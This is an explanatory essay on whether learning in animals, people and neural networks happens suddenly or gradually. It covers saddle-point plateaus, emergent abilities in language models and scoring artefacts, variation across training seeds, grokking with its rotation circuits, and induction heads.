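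The plateaus occur because learning slows near saddle points. A saddle point is like the top of a mountain pass, where the ground is level but there is a way down. For example, when every weight is zero, gradient descent makes no corrections, but even a tiny push in the right direction starts the network learning. A larger network may pass several saddle points. At each one, it has learned the strongest regularities but not the next one, so its error falls in steps.

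It is unclear how far this explanation extends to the networks in everyday use. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), mathematicians have established the full sequence for linear networks and for some two-layer nonlinear networks trained on particular data, but it remains an open problem for deeper networks. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) analyses the first escape from a saddle in deep networks with a common type of nonlinear unit. Experiments had already found several plateaus in such networks, so the pattern occurs there even though the theory is incomplete. Nobody has derived a jump like the one in the Manufactoria model from these equations.

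Whether jumps appear also depends on the training method. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with a simplified form of Muon, a newer method. Gradient descent changes the weights most along the strongest regularities, whereas simplified Muon changes them equally along all regularities. In a deep linear network, it avoids the saddles and learns the regularities together, without the usual jumps. A network that learns everything at once may, however, rely more on coincidental cues in its training data. Since the same network can learn the same task with or without a series of jumps, a jump may be better evidence of how the network learned than of what it learned.

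### Stages of learning in mice

Animals also pass through plateaus, and some of their behaviour fits a two-layer model better than a single-layer one. In *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025) showed mice a striped pattern on the left or right of a screen. The mice earned water by turning a wheel to centre the pattern. Some trials had no pattern, and the mice then received water at random. The rules stayed the same from the first day, so any change in strategy came from the mice. Of 40 mice, 30 reached 70% correct, typically after 19 days and about 3,400 trials.

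At first the mice ignored the patterns, and many came to favour one side, as rats had done in the 1930s. While their accuracy was still at chance, they began to respond faster when a pattern was present. Dopamine release in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in learning from reward, also began to follow the patterns. So the mice had started to learn about the patterns before their choices improved. Many then adopted a one-sided strategy, such as turning the wheel one way for a pattern on the right and the other way when the right side was empty. A mouse's early bias predicted which pattern it would rely on weeks later. At least for this task, that is hard to reconcile with Lashley's view that practice before the solution is irrelevant.

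Liebana and colleagues modelled the mice with a small network that learned from reward. A version with one layer of adjustable weights did not reproduce the mice's initial plateau or their one-sided strategies. With two layers, the model passed near a series of saddle points that corresponded to the strategies. Near one, it was biased to the right, and near a later one, it responded to the right-hand pattern and gave the other answer when that pattern was absent. Simulated mice that never learned the task stayed close to the early saddle points, which may explain why some real mice failed despite long training.

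The fit depended partly on how the model was built. A version in which every input connected to every hidden unit did not reproduce the data, although a larger network that received images of the screen did. The mice's stages are evidence that gradual learning in animals can have plateaus, but the mice took weeks to learn, whereas Sultan turned to the box in a few seconds.

### A hidden rule about colour

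Löwe and colleagues tested whether gradual learning can match the faster switches that people make. Their participants saw a cloud of moving dots, either orange or purple, and learned from feedback after each trial which of two keys to press. At first only the direction of movement mattered, and the colour was random. On the hardest trials 5% of the dots moved together, and people were right only about 60% of the time. Then, without announcement, the colour began to indicate the correct key on every trial, so anyone who noticed could ignore the movement and answer easily.

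To identify sudden switches, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each person's accuracy on the hardest trials. They counted a switch as sudden if the curve was steeper than every curve in a control group of 20 people, for whom the colour stayed random. Of 99 people, 49 switched suddenly, and 39 of them said afterwards that they had used the colour. Another 18 people reported using it but did not have a jump steep enough to count. The behavioural test therefore overlaps with conscious discovery but does not measure the same thing. The sample was also selective, because the researchers had excluded 96 people who did not learn the movement rule well enough.

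Löwe and colleagues then trained 99 networks on the same task, adjusting the movement signal so that each network began with about the same accuracy as one of the people.

| | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden switches | 49 of 99 | 46 of 99 |
| Mean delay after the colour became informative | 130 trials | 175 trials |
| Accuracy on the hardest trials just before the switch | 62% | 66% |
| Accuracy on the hardest trials just after the switch | 83% | 86% |

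Each network had only two inputs, one for movement and one for colour. It multiplied each input by a weight and then by a second number called a gate, added the results, and chose a key according to whether the total was positive or negative. The weight and the gate are the *a* and *b* of the earlier example, and both began at 0.01. The difference is that the training method penalised the gates for being large, which pushed the gate of a useless input towards zero. It also added a little random noise to every correction. For the colour gate, when it is positive, the rule is:

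change in gate = 0.6 × (colour input × colour weight × error − 0.07) + noise

The penalty of 0.07 does not shrink as the gate gets smaller, so the gate can open only if the first term exceeds it or noise helps. The size of the colour input averaged 0.22. When the colour became informative, the colour weight averaged 1.2 in the networks that would later switch and 0.4 in the rest. Without noise, the gate can grow when the error exceeds about 0.27 if the colour weight is 1.2, but the error must exceed about 0.8 if the weight is 0.4, which is close to the error of a network with no information.

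At this point colour did not visibly affect either group's answers, because their colour gates were all close to zero. Before the change, the future switchers had even done slightly worse than the rest on hard trials, at 58% correct against 64%. Löwe and colleagues describe the larger weights as "silent knowledge", but the term is misleading for the period before the rule changed, when colour was random and the weights could not encode what it meant. The weights had grown through accumulated noise, and they made the network ready to learn the rule once there was one. Actual learning about colour began soon after the change. Within five trials, the colour gates of the future switchers were receiving larger corrections, long before most of these networks answered differently. Colour information then built up in the weights and gates together until it dominated the choice.

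To test whether the weights mattered, the researchers gave 99 new networks the average weights of the switchers and left the gates alone. The share that switched suddenly rose from 46.5% to 70.7%. Spence lacked this kind of evidence that changing a hidden strength affects how often the jump occurs later. The starting weights were not the whole explanation, since almost 30% of the networks still didn't switch. No network switched without noise, and a stronger penalty made switches rarer and later.

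When the researchers removed the penalty, or replaced it with one that weakens as a gate approaches zero, the networks no longer showed the variable delays or the division into switchers and non-switchers seen in humans. As a group, these networks discovered the colour rule sooner and so did better on the task. Some still improved abruptly, so the penalty explains the timing and selectivity of the switches more than their suddenness. A network with a hidden layer of 48 units and the original type of penalty produced sudden, delayed switches in 18.2% of runs, so the effect also occurs in a slightly more realistic network but is less common.

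Löwe and colleagues ran two further experiments to test whether people had switched only because the hardest trials prompted them to look for another strategy. In one, the hardest trials appeared only late in the task. In the other, the researchers removed all information about movement from the hardest trials. Many people still switched suddenly in both experiments.

### Finding a feature and learning to use it

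These results undermine Köhler's inference that sudden improvement reflects a process beyond association. A network that applies the same error-correcting rule on every trial can fail for a long time and then improve abruptly, though only in some runs. A gradual rule can therefore imitate a human switch, but this does not prove that people use one. Löwe and colleagues chose the penalty, and they set the learning rate to match how quickly people learned on average. Their networks show a possible mechanism, as Lind's simulations did for planning in apes and ravens.

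The researchers don't address the feeling of insight beyond suggesting that an abrupt change in behaviour could cause it. Their task also differs from Köhler's. The participants already had a strategy that worked fairly well, so they were not stuck on a problem. They also received feedback on every trial, unlike Epstein's pigeons on their first attempt.

A larger limitation is that the researchers supplied the colour as a separate input, so each network had to learn that colour mattered but not that the dots had a colour. Köhler's apes, by contrast, supposedly came to see a box in a new way, and a defender of structure or concepts can reply that finding the useful feature is the difficult part. This objection also applies to the network with 48 hidden units, which received the same two inputs.

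A model that is given complete skills and a network that must build them can produce almost the same jumps, so success curves alone cannot show which kind of learning took place. *Position* (2025) describes a model by Nam and colleagues that receives the skills as inputs and only has to learn how much to use each one. It learns every skill along an S-shaped curve, with the most frequent skills first. The researchers compared it with an ordinary two-layer network that had to build the skills itself. Each skill consisted of judging whether a few chosen digits contained an odd or even number of ones. After being fitted to the first skill, the model accurately predicted when the network would acquire the others.

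## Are the jumps real or made by the way ability is measured?

Löwe and colleagues could call a switch sudden because they had a record of every trial. The best-known jumps in language models are based on much less data, often a single score from each of a few finished models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) first proposed that such models gain abilities abruptly as they grow. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the trend in the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it.

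One of their examples is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion connections, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports a jump of this kind. A model with six billion connections got 1% of the answers right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. The figures include no model between the last two, which differ more than thirteenfold in size, so they can't show how steeply ability rose.

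### All-or-nothing scores

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attribute many of these jumps to strict scoring, which gives credit only when the whole answer is right, as in the earlier example of a ten-step task. If errors are independent, then:

chance that the whole answer is right ≈ *p*^*L*

Here *p* is the chance that one token is right and *L* is the number of tokens. For an answer of ten tokens, the formula gives these results:

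| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

The first improvement removes three errors per answer and raises the strict score by 11 points, while the second removes only one and a half errors and raises it by 49 points. A short test makes the contrast even sharper, because with 100 questions the weakest of these models would score zero about nine times in ten and appear unable to do the task at all.

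Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the jumps come from the way ability is measured. They gave GPT-3 models of different sizes two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. Under all-or-nothing scoring, performance on the longer answers jumped as model size increased. When the researchers instead counted the token changes, additions and deletions needed to correct each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly with size. A larger set of test questions showed that even the smallest models did better than chance under all-or-nothing scoring.

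The researchers also examined the claimed jumps on BIG-Bench, a collection of about 220 tasks. Over 92% of the jumps appeared under two scoring methods, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the model rates the correct option highest. The tasks can be combined with about 40 scoring methods and 10 model families in tens of thousands of ways, so a few combinations might show a jump by chance. Finally, the researchers produced a jump on purpose. They trained networks of increasing size to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly with size, but the number of photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly.

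The rise from 11% to 60% in correct sums is no reason to think that the network has acquired a new procedure, because steady gains on single digits would produce it. Strict scoring is still reasonable, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and anyone who needs correct sums will care about the rise. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors in real answers are not independent, and they don't claim that real jumps never happen.

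### Jumps that remain under graded scores

Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. On six of the BIG-Bench tasks, they found that larger models assigned higher probability to the correct answers even at sizes where the usual scores stayed near chance. But they thought the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long answer.

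Multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold. If there are two options, raising the probability of the right one from 0.40 to 0.49 leaves the score at zero, but raising it to 0.51 gives full marks. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, the jumps they examined disappeared.

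*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* reports the opposite for two other multiple-choice tests: MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. This 2024 paper scored models at intermediate points in training. Accuracy, the probability of the right option and the Brier score all began to improve markedly only once the model's loss on its training text had fallen below a certain level. Changing the score does not remove every threshold. But a threshold in loss need not be a sudden event in training, because an ability that begins to grow at a certain loss may still develop slowly if the loss falls slowly.

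### The same network trained hundreds of times

Both sides of this debate mostly compared one model per size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025) trained many networks that differed only in random seed and found that on several tasks the networks fell into separate groups.

| Task | Networks | Runs per setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 40-digit numbers after training on up to 35 digits | Transformers with 1 to 12 layers | 200 | No success at the smallest size; two groups at many larger sizes |
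| Count through 60 numbers after training on up to 30 | Transformers with 1 to 8 layers | 250 | All failed with one layer; two groups at intermediate sizes; few or no failures at the largest |
| Turn statements into questions | Transformers with 3 to 6 layers | 80 | Scores around 70% with three layers; with six, most scored 100% and some 0% |
| Answer MMLU questions after limited retraining | Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion connections | 80 | With 10% MMLU questions in the training data, one group near 0% and another at 25% or more |

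When some training runs succeed and others fail, a steady rise in the share that succeed can look like a jump. Suppose that successful runs score 100 and failed runs score 0, and that 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of runs succeed at four increasing model sizes. The average score rises by 20 points at each step, but the most common score goes from 0 to 100 between the second size and the third. A laboratory that trains one model per size will see a jump wherever one model fails and the next succeeds. The addition results followed this pattern. The most common accuracy jumped at a certain size, while the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs mostly changed gradually.

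The one real threshold was at three layers. Among networks of the same width, no shallower network had a very successful run, which suggests that shallower ones could not learn the general method. But most runs succeeded only at depths well above three layers, so a researcher with one run per size could easily have placed the threshold too high.

Zhao and colleagues also scored each addition problem by the loss on its worst token, a measure that changes smoothly as the network improves. The runs still formed two groups, so strict scoring did not produce the split. On MMLU, the graded score even separated weak runs that looked alike when the researchers counted only correct answers.

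Networks that scored 0% on the question task had still learned something, because they consistently followed the wrong rule, while those that scored 100% consistently followed the right one. The task was to form a question by moving the right verb to the front of a sentence such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." English grammar requires "does", the main verb's auxiliary, but a network that always moves the first auxiliary will choose "doesn't". Both rules fitted the training questions, and only the test questions distinguished between them. In this case the two groups fit a structural account, since the networks seem to have learned different procedures rather than different amounts of the same skill.

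Training many large models from scratch would have cost too much, so for the MMLU result the researchers took a trained model, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, and trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. The group that scored near 0% had failed to learn to answer in the required form; even guessing among the four options would have earned 25%. A jump on this test can therefore reflect learning how to give an answer, with little change in what the model knows about history or law.

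Zhao and colleagues compared networks at the end of training. The networks fell into groups with sharply different outcomes, but those in the successful group may have improved gradually.

### Smooth averages of abrupt learners

Psychologists had found the same problem with averages in animal studies. In 2004, Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam used individual records from a range of conditioning experiments to argue that smooth group learning curves hide abrupt individual ones.

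A group's average response can match gradual learning exactly. Suppose each animal does nothing until a certain trial and then responds at full strength, and that on every trial a fifth of the remaining animals start responding. The average response is 20% of its maximum after the first trial, 36% after the second and 48.8% after the third. The delta rule produced the same values for the bell and the food, although no animal in this group follows that rule.

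*Slow or sudden*, a review for neuroscientists, recounts that Krechevsky insisted in the 1930s that valid information about behaviour comes only from studying individuals. It argues that the later practice of averaging over groups helped make this kind of learning seem slow and gradual.

But an individual curve does not reveal its cause either. Harris (2011), in *The acquisition of conditioned responding*, gave rats 360 trials in which a light or sound lasted 30 seconds and ended with a food pellet, and counted how often each rat put its head into the food tray. For 22 rats, he compared two curves. One was flexible enough to describe anything from a gradual rise to a sudden step. The other assumed that associative strength grows by error correction from the first trial, but that the rat responds only once this strength passes a threshold:

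response = associative strength − threshold (or zero, if the result is negative)

The flexible curve and the threshold curve fitted almost equally well. For one rat that took unusually long to start, the flexible curve explained 63% of the variation in its responses and the threshold curve 62%. For a more typical rat, the figures were 39% and 38%. The more typical rat took 75 trials to go from 10% to 90% of its final response rate, so the change was not sudden. Harris's results count against the idea that conditioning always appears in one step, although the responses varied so much between trials that neither curve described them closely.

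An individual's abrupt rise could have several explanations. A threshold, like the one in Harris's equation, can delay a response while learning builds gradually, as Spence argued for discrimination problems. Two layers of weights can produce an S-shaped curve without any threshold. Gallistel favoured the explanation that the animal gathers evidence about when or how often food comes and starts to respond when it has enough. His theory rejects associative strength, but it also involves an unseen build-up before the behaviour changes. An abrupt curve is therefore not enough to distinguish an associative process from a process of weighing evidence. To do that, researchers need to know what was building up and whether changing it would change the time of the jump.

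### Breakthroughs inside a smooth loss curve

A language model's loss is also an average over thousands of different predictions. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) described in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* how this averaging can hide jumps within a single run. In a modified version of the language model BERT, improvements in using longer and shorter stretches of context came one after another, while the overall loss fell smoothly.

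Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for sudden jumps in ability without deciding in advance which skills to measure. They trained a transformer with nine million connections to add three-digit numbers and followed its loss on each digit of the answers. Grouping the digits by the shape of their loss curves separated them by position, such as hundreds or thousands, but did not reveal when the network learned to carry a one from the column to the right. Even in the group with the largest share of carries, only 51% of the digits involved one.

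The researchers then split the movement of the weights during training into separate directions, as one can split a diagonal walk into a northward part and an eastward part. They chose the directions in which the loss curved most steeply and estimated how much movement along each one had changed the loss on each digit. When they grouped the digits again using these estimates, one group was 97% carries. More than a third of the new groups showed a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves did.

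The method also found grammatical groups in a model with 40 million connections trained on Wikipedia. One group contained places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. The model's loss on these words fell smoothly overall, but the part of the drop that came from one direction happened abruptly.

These results make hidden jumps plausible, but they are weaker evidence for jumps in ability. Movement in one direction can suddenly reduce the loss on a digit while movement in the others compensates, so the network's answers still improve smoothly. The researchers also examined dozens of directions, so they had many chances to find a sharp curve, though chance is unlikely to explain a group with 97% carries. Kangaslahti and colleagues conclude that a model either knows a concept or does not, with little in between. Their evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because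 they studied small models and did not test whether the network used carrying as a general procedure.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* tracks several graded measures during training, including word length and vocabulary. They changed abruptly at about the same time. This makes it less likely that the scoring method produced the jumps, but several measures of the same model can easily change together, and none of these tests problem solving.

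### Leaps between generations of models

The most striking recent rises come from comparing newly released models. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out how to succeed in unfamiliar, game-like environments, all of which people can solve. When the test was released in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported that the best score among available models was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July. In September it reported 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the environments.

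This is rapid progress, but it is weak evidence of sudden learning, for the same reasons that the differences between models on the Manufactoria puzzles are weak evidence. The systems come from two companies and differ in their training, size and methods, and nobody repeated the training with other seeds to see how much luck contributed. Astra might have acquired the relevant skills steadily throughout training, or in many small jumps at different times.

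Here too, the score depended on how it was measured. On the day it reported 62.7% for Astra, the foundation also reported 99.9% for the same model on a second harness, which used features that OpenAI had designed to help the model manage its record of earlier steps. This change in the surrounding software raised the score by 37 points, more than the gap between Astra's standard score and that of Claude Opus 5.

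### Jumps within a single training run

The best evidence for a real jump comes from measuring one skill repeatedly while one network learns. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports such measurements for Pythia, a set of language models whose makers had saved copies throughout training. It covers five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million connections, with ten seeds for each. In one task, the model saw a sequence of numbers that began to repeat and had to predict the next number.

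In the plotted run, the probability of the right number stayed very small for a long time, then rose sharply between two consecutive saved copies of the model. The copies were 1,000 steps apart in a 143,000-step run, so the rise took less than 1% of training. The random seed affected when the skill appeared, and some of the smaller models never learned it. All the models with 160 million or 410 million parameters learned it, and larger models generally did so earlier. The researchers found similarly abrupt learning on three other tasks, including one that required naming the right person in a sentence. They attribute these jumps to changes in the models' attention patterns.

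Schaeffer's objection has little force here because the answer was a single token, so small gains could not compound over a long answer. The researchers also tracked the answer's probability as well as whether it was right. They compared each network with its own earlier state, so differences in size or training data cannot explain the jumps. Their main tests used one example per task because different examples of a skill become solvable at slightly different times, and an average over many would look somewhat smoother. The researchers report that their findings also hold for larger sets.

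The Manufactoria jump has some of the same strengths, since it occurred within one run and the model's size never changed. However, its all-or-nothing reward is a weakness. The formula for independent errors fits this case poorly, because a single fault can make a program fail many tests. Steady improvements to the programs might therefore have produced much of the rise. A record of how many tests the programs passed at each step would help settle this, and runs with other seeds would show whether the jump always came at the same point.

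Measured this way, a jump occurs in a particular skill during a particular training run. The evidence does not support the broader claim that language models as a whole suddenly become more capable at a fixed size.

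## What changes inside a network when the jump comes?

Köhler could only watch Sultan, but researchers who study a network can read every weight, remove or replace parts, and see how its answers change. They have done this most thoroughly with small transformers on simple tasks, where they have identified circuits, sets of connected parts that carry out a recognisable computation.

### Filling in a table of sums

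In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of an arithmetic table and tested them on the rest. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with half the table for training. The network got nearly all the training entries right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of solving the test entries until about step 100,000, and it needed almost a million steps to get nearly all of them right.

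Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input made 8 more like 7 than like 50. Associationists often explain success on new cases by their similarity to old ones, but here the network had to learn from the table which numbers were similar in useful ways.

Simple links cannot fill in the missing entries. A link from each pair of numbers to its answer works for the training pairs but gives no answer for a new pair. Links could instead run from each single number to each possible answer, with the highest total score winning. For addition, this fails even if the network is trained on the whole table. Across all entries, every link counts exactly once towards the right answer's score, because each number occurs exactly once with each right answer. Every link also counts exactly once towards the score of the wrong answer that is one too high. The two scores therefore have the same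 total over the table, so the right answer can't score higher in every entry.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happened inside a network that made such a jump. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised the training pairs, and after about 10,000 passes through them it also solved nearly all the others.

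The network had turned addition into rotation. On a clock of 12, each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, so the answer is 2. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which give the position of a point on a circle. It combines two angles with these formulas:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

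For 9 and 5, the first formula gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87, which are the cosine and sine of 60°. Both formulas multiply a sine or cosine for one number by a sine or cosine for the other. Separate links from the two numbers cannot do this multiplication.

The network then scores every possible answer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this step to winding the clock back from the sum by each candidate in turn. The score is the cosine of the angle that remains:

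| Candidate answer to 9 + 5 | Remaining angle | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 1 |
| 1 or 3 | 30° | 0.87 |
| 5 or 11 | 90° | 0 |
| 8 | 180° | −1 |

With 113 numbers on the circle, some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. The network solves this by using five circles, each with the numbers in a different order. An answer 8 too high scores 0.998 on one circle but −0.990 on another. Only the right answer scores 1 on all five, so it has the highest total.

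Nanda and colleagues first noticed the circles in the numbers that the network stores for each symbol. Only six of the 56 possible circles were noticeable there, and the later parts of the network used five of them. For each of 433 of the 512 hidden units, a single circle accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the unit's activity. A sum of cosine scores from the five circles accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's final scores.

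A pattern can exist in a network without affecting its answers, so the removal tests are stronger evidence. Removing any one of the five circles from the final scores made the loss much worse, while removing everything except them cut the loss by 70%. When the researchers removed the circles from the activity of the hidden units, the network did worse than guessing evenly among the 113 answers. Four networks trained with other seeds used the same method with three or four circles, though not the same ones.

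### The circuit forms before the test score rises

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which circles the finished network used, they measured how much it had relied on them earlier in training. They calculated its loss on the training pairs with the circles removed, and its loss with only the circles kept.

| Passes through the training pairs | Loss with the circles removed | Loss with only the circles kept | Ordinary loss on new pairs |
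|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The network memorised the training pairs in the first period. In the second, its answers to those pairs depended increasingly on rotation, although its performance hardly changed. By about pass 9,400 it had a working rotation circuit, but the remaining memorisation still caused errors on new pairs. Its test score jumped as that memorisation faded.

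In this case the network had acquired its procedure gradually, before the jump. Spence argued that practice before a sudden solution builds up something useful, and these measurements support him over Lashley, at least for this network. The measures have a practical weakness because the researchers had to know the final circles before they could track them. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when a jump will come.

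They attribute the fading of the memorised answers to weight decay, a common addition to gradient descent that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The rotation circuit can answer the training pairs with smaller weights than memorisation needs. Once it can do so, losing the memorised answers no longer increases the error, and weight decay gradually shrinks the weights that store them. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other method that favours simpler solutions.

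Researchers disagree about whether grokking always needs weight decay. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) credits Power and colleagues with finding weight decay essential and treats it as a threshold that a network must pass before the circles can form. But Power and colleagues turned weight decay off for their best-known run. They found that weight decay more than halved the amount of training data needed compared with most other methods, not that it was essential. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) argues that weight decay can change the delay without being necessary for it. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025), other penalties on the weights also led to grokking. With one of them, the usual measure of overall weight size rose while the network learned to generalise.

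Weight decay affects when the jump comes. In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) derived a formula for linear models which predicts that, when weight decay is weak, halving it roughly doubles the delay. Delays in modular addition followed the formula. However, *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that weight decay works well only within a narrow range.

A late jump does not prove that a network contains a circuit like this one. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) produced grokking in linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to data and has no hidden layers.

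### Which circular method?

Researchers have since disputed whether networks add angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. They concluded that standard transformers used the rotation method, which they called the Clock, but that networks forced to give both numbers equal attention used a different method, the Pizza.

The Pizza method averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a clock of 12, the midpoint of 9 and 5 lies towards 7, and the midpoint of 12 and 2 lies towards 1. Both pairs add up to 2 on the clock, and both midpoints are on the line through 1 and 7. Pairs with a different sum fall on a different line, so the line identifies the sum. The method fails when the numbers are opposite each other, such as 10 and 4, because their midpoint is the centre of the clock, where all the lines cross. With 59 numbers,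 no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. One such network got 32.8% of sums right when the researchers left it with one circle and 91.4% with three, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle may not be on another.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both kinds of network, the inputs to the hidden units for a given circle filled the flat disc that averaging would produce, and responses were strongest when the two numbers were close together. They concluded that both kinds use the same algorithm and that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not arise in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also proposes that all of them use one method, an approximate version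 of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers.

Researchers have not settled what changes inside a network when the jump comes. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applied Zhong and colleagues' main measure to networks trained with several different learning rules. Every network scored at least 0.976 on this measure, which runs from 0 to 1, so none fell below the 0.6 cutoff for a Pizza. Tests based on the final scores and tests based on the geometry of the hidden layer may therefore classify networks differently.

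In all the rival accounts of the usual solution, the network places the numbers on circles and combines the two positions, though Zhong and colleagues found some networks that used no circle. What these accounts have in common matters more than the exact method for deciding whether the jump requires more than associative learning.

The circles come from relations in the table. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a network trained on multiplication turns it into addition by treating each number as a power of one base number. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. Adding the exponents gives 3⁵, which is 5 modulo 7, and 2 × 6 = 12 is also 5. Power and colleagues had pointed out that, to a network given only arbitrary symbols, multiplication modulo a prime is just a relabelled addition table, apart from zero. Both tasks use the same numbers, but the network arranges them differently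 because the tasks relate them differently.

### The induction head

Rotation is useful for a narrow kind of problem, whereas the induction head helps transformers with almost any text. Each layer of a transformer normally contains several attention heads, each with its own attention pattern. An induction head continues a sequence "A B … A" with B, whatever A and B are. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tracked how these heads formed in 34 transformers.

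One of their examples is the opening of the first Harry Potter book, which mentions Mrs Dursley several times. Treating each name as a single token, the model can predict "Dursley" after a later "Mrs" as follows:

1. A head in an earlier layer passes information from each token to the next one, so the position of "Dursley" now also carries the information that the token before it was "Mrs".
2. When the model reaches the later "Mrs", the induction head gives most of its attention to positions whose previous token was "Mrs". That leads it to "Dursley".
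3. The head copies the token it finds there, which makes "Dursley" a more likely prediction.

A stored link between two particular tokens can't do this, because the weights stay fixed while the model reads. If the training text mentioned Mrs Smith most often, a link from "Mrs" would favour "Smith" in every book, including one where the right continuation is "Dursley". Olsson and colleagues also tested for induction heads with repeated sequences of random tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs, and most of them will never have occurred together in training. Training could strengthen links only for the pairs it had covered, so even a more elaborate link, which predicted B after A only if "A B" had occurred earlier in the text, would not help with the rest.

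In Olsson and colleagues' models, induction heads formed abruptly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. At the same time, the models became much better at using earlier text. The researchers measured this by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a passage with the loss at the 50th. The gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A gap of 0.4 means that the typical probability of the right token was about 1.5 times as high at the later position. A one-layer model never developed induction heads, which is expected if the circuit needs two heads in different layers.

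The researchers then changed the design so that each position gave attention direct access to the token before it. One layer was now enough in principle, and the improvement appeared in one-layer models and came earlier in deeper ones. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of the benefit from earlier text.

The evidence is weaker for large models because the researchers had few saved copies from training and no removal tests. In these models, both changes might have a common cause, such as the model learning to combine its layers.

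*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found that cutting the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output in a small, fully trained transformer lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Earlier in training, those heads had contributed directly to the answers, possibly through fixed links among particular tokens. If so, the network began with something like ordinary associations and later relied on a circuit that does not depend on particular tokens.

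### Giving a network the right attention pattern

Baherwani and colleagues tested whether new attention patterns cause the jumps in Pythia models or merely accompany them. For a given problem, they took the first saved copy of a model that solved it and the copy saved just before. They ran both copies on the same text, then made the earlier copy use the later copy's attention pattern, one head at a time, without changing its weights. For each head, they recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose.

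No single head explained the jump, but when the researchers transferred the patterns of the 16 most effective heads together, the earlier copy recovered most of the later one's performance. For a repeated sequence, these heads included one that attended to the previous token and another that attended to the token to be copied, much like the two parts of an induction circuit. In a problem about John and Mary, one head gave much of its attention to "John" in the earlier copy but most of it to "Mary", the right answer, in the later copy.

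This is causal evidence that attention was the main thing the earlier copy lacked, although the researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same example. The heads also varied between examples; in the largest models, the sets for two copying examples overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The later copy had already worked out where to attend in that particular text, so the transfer gave the earlier copy the result but not the procedure it lacked for finding it.

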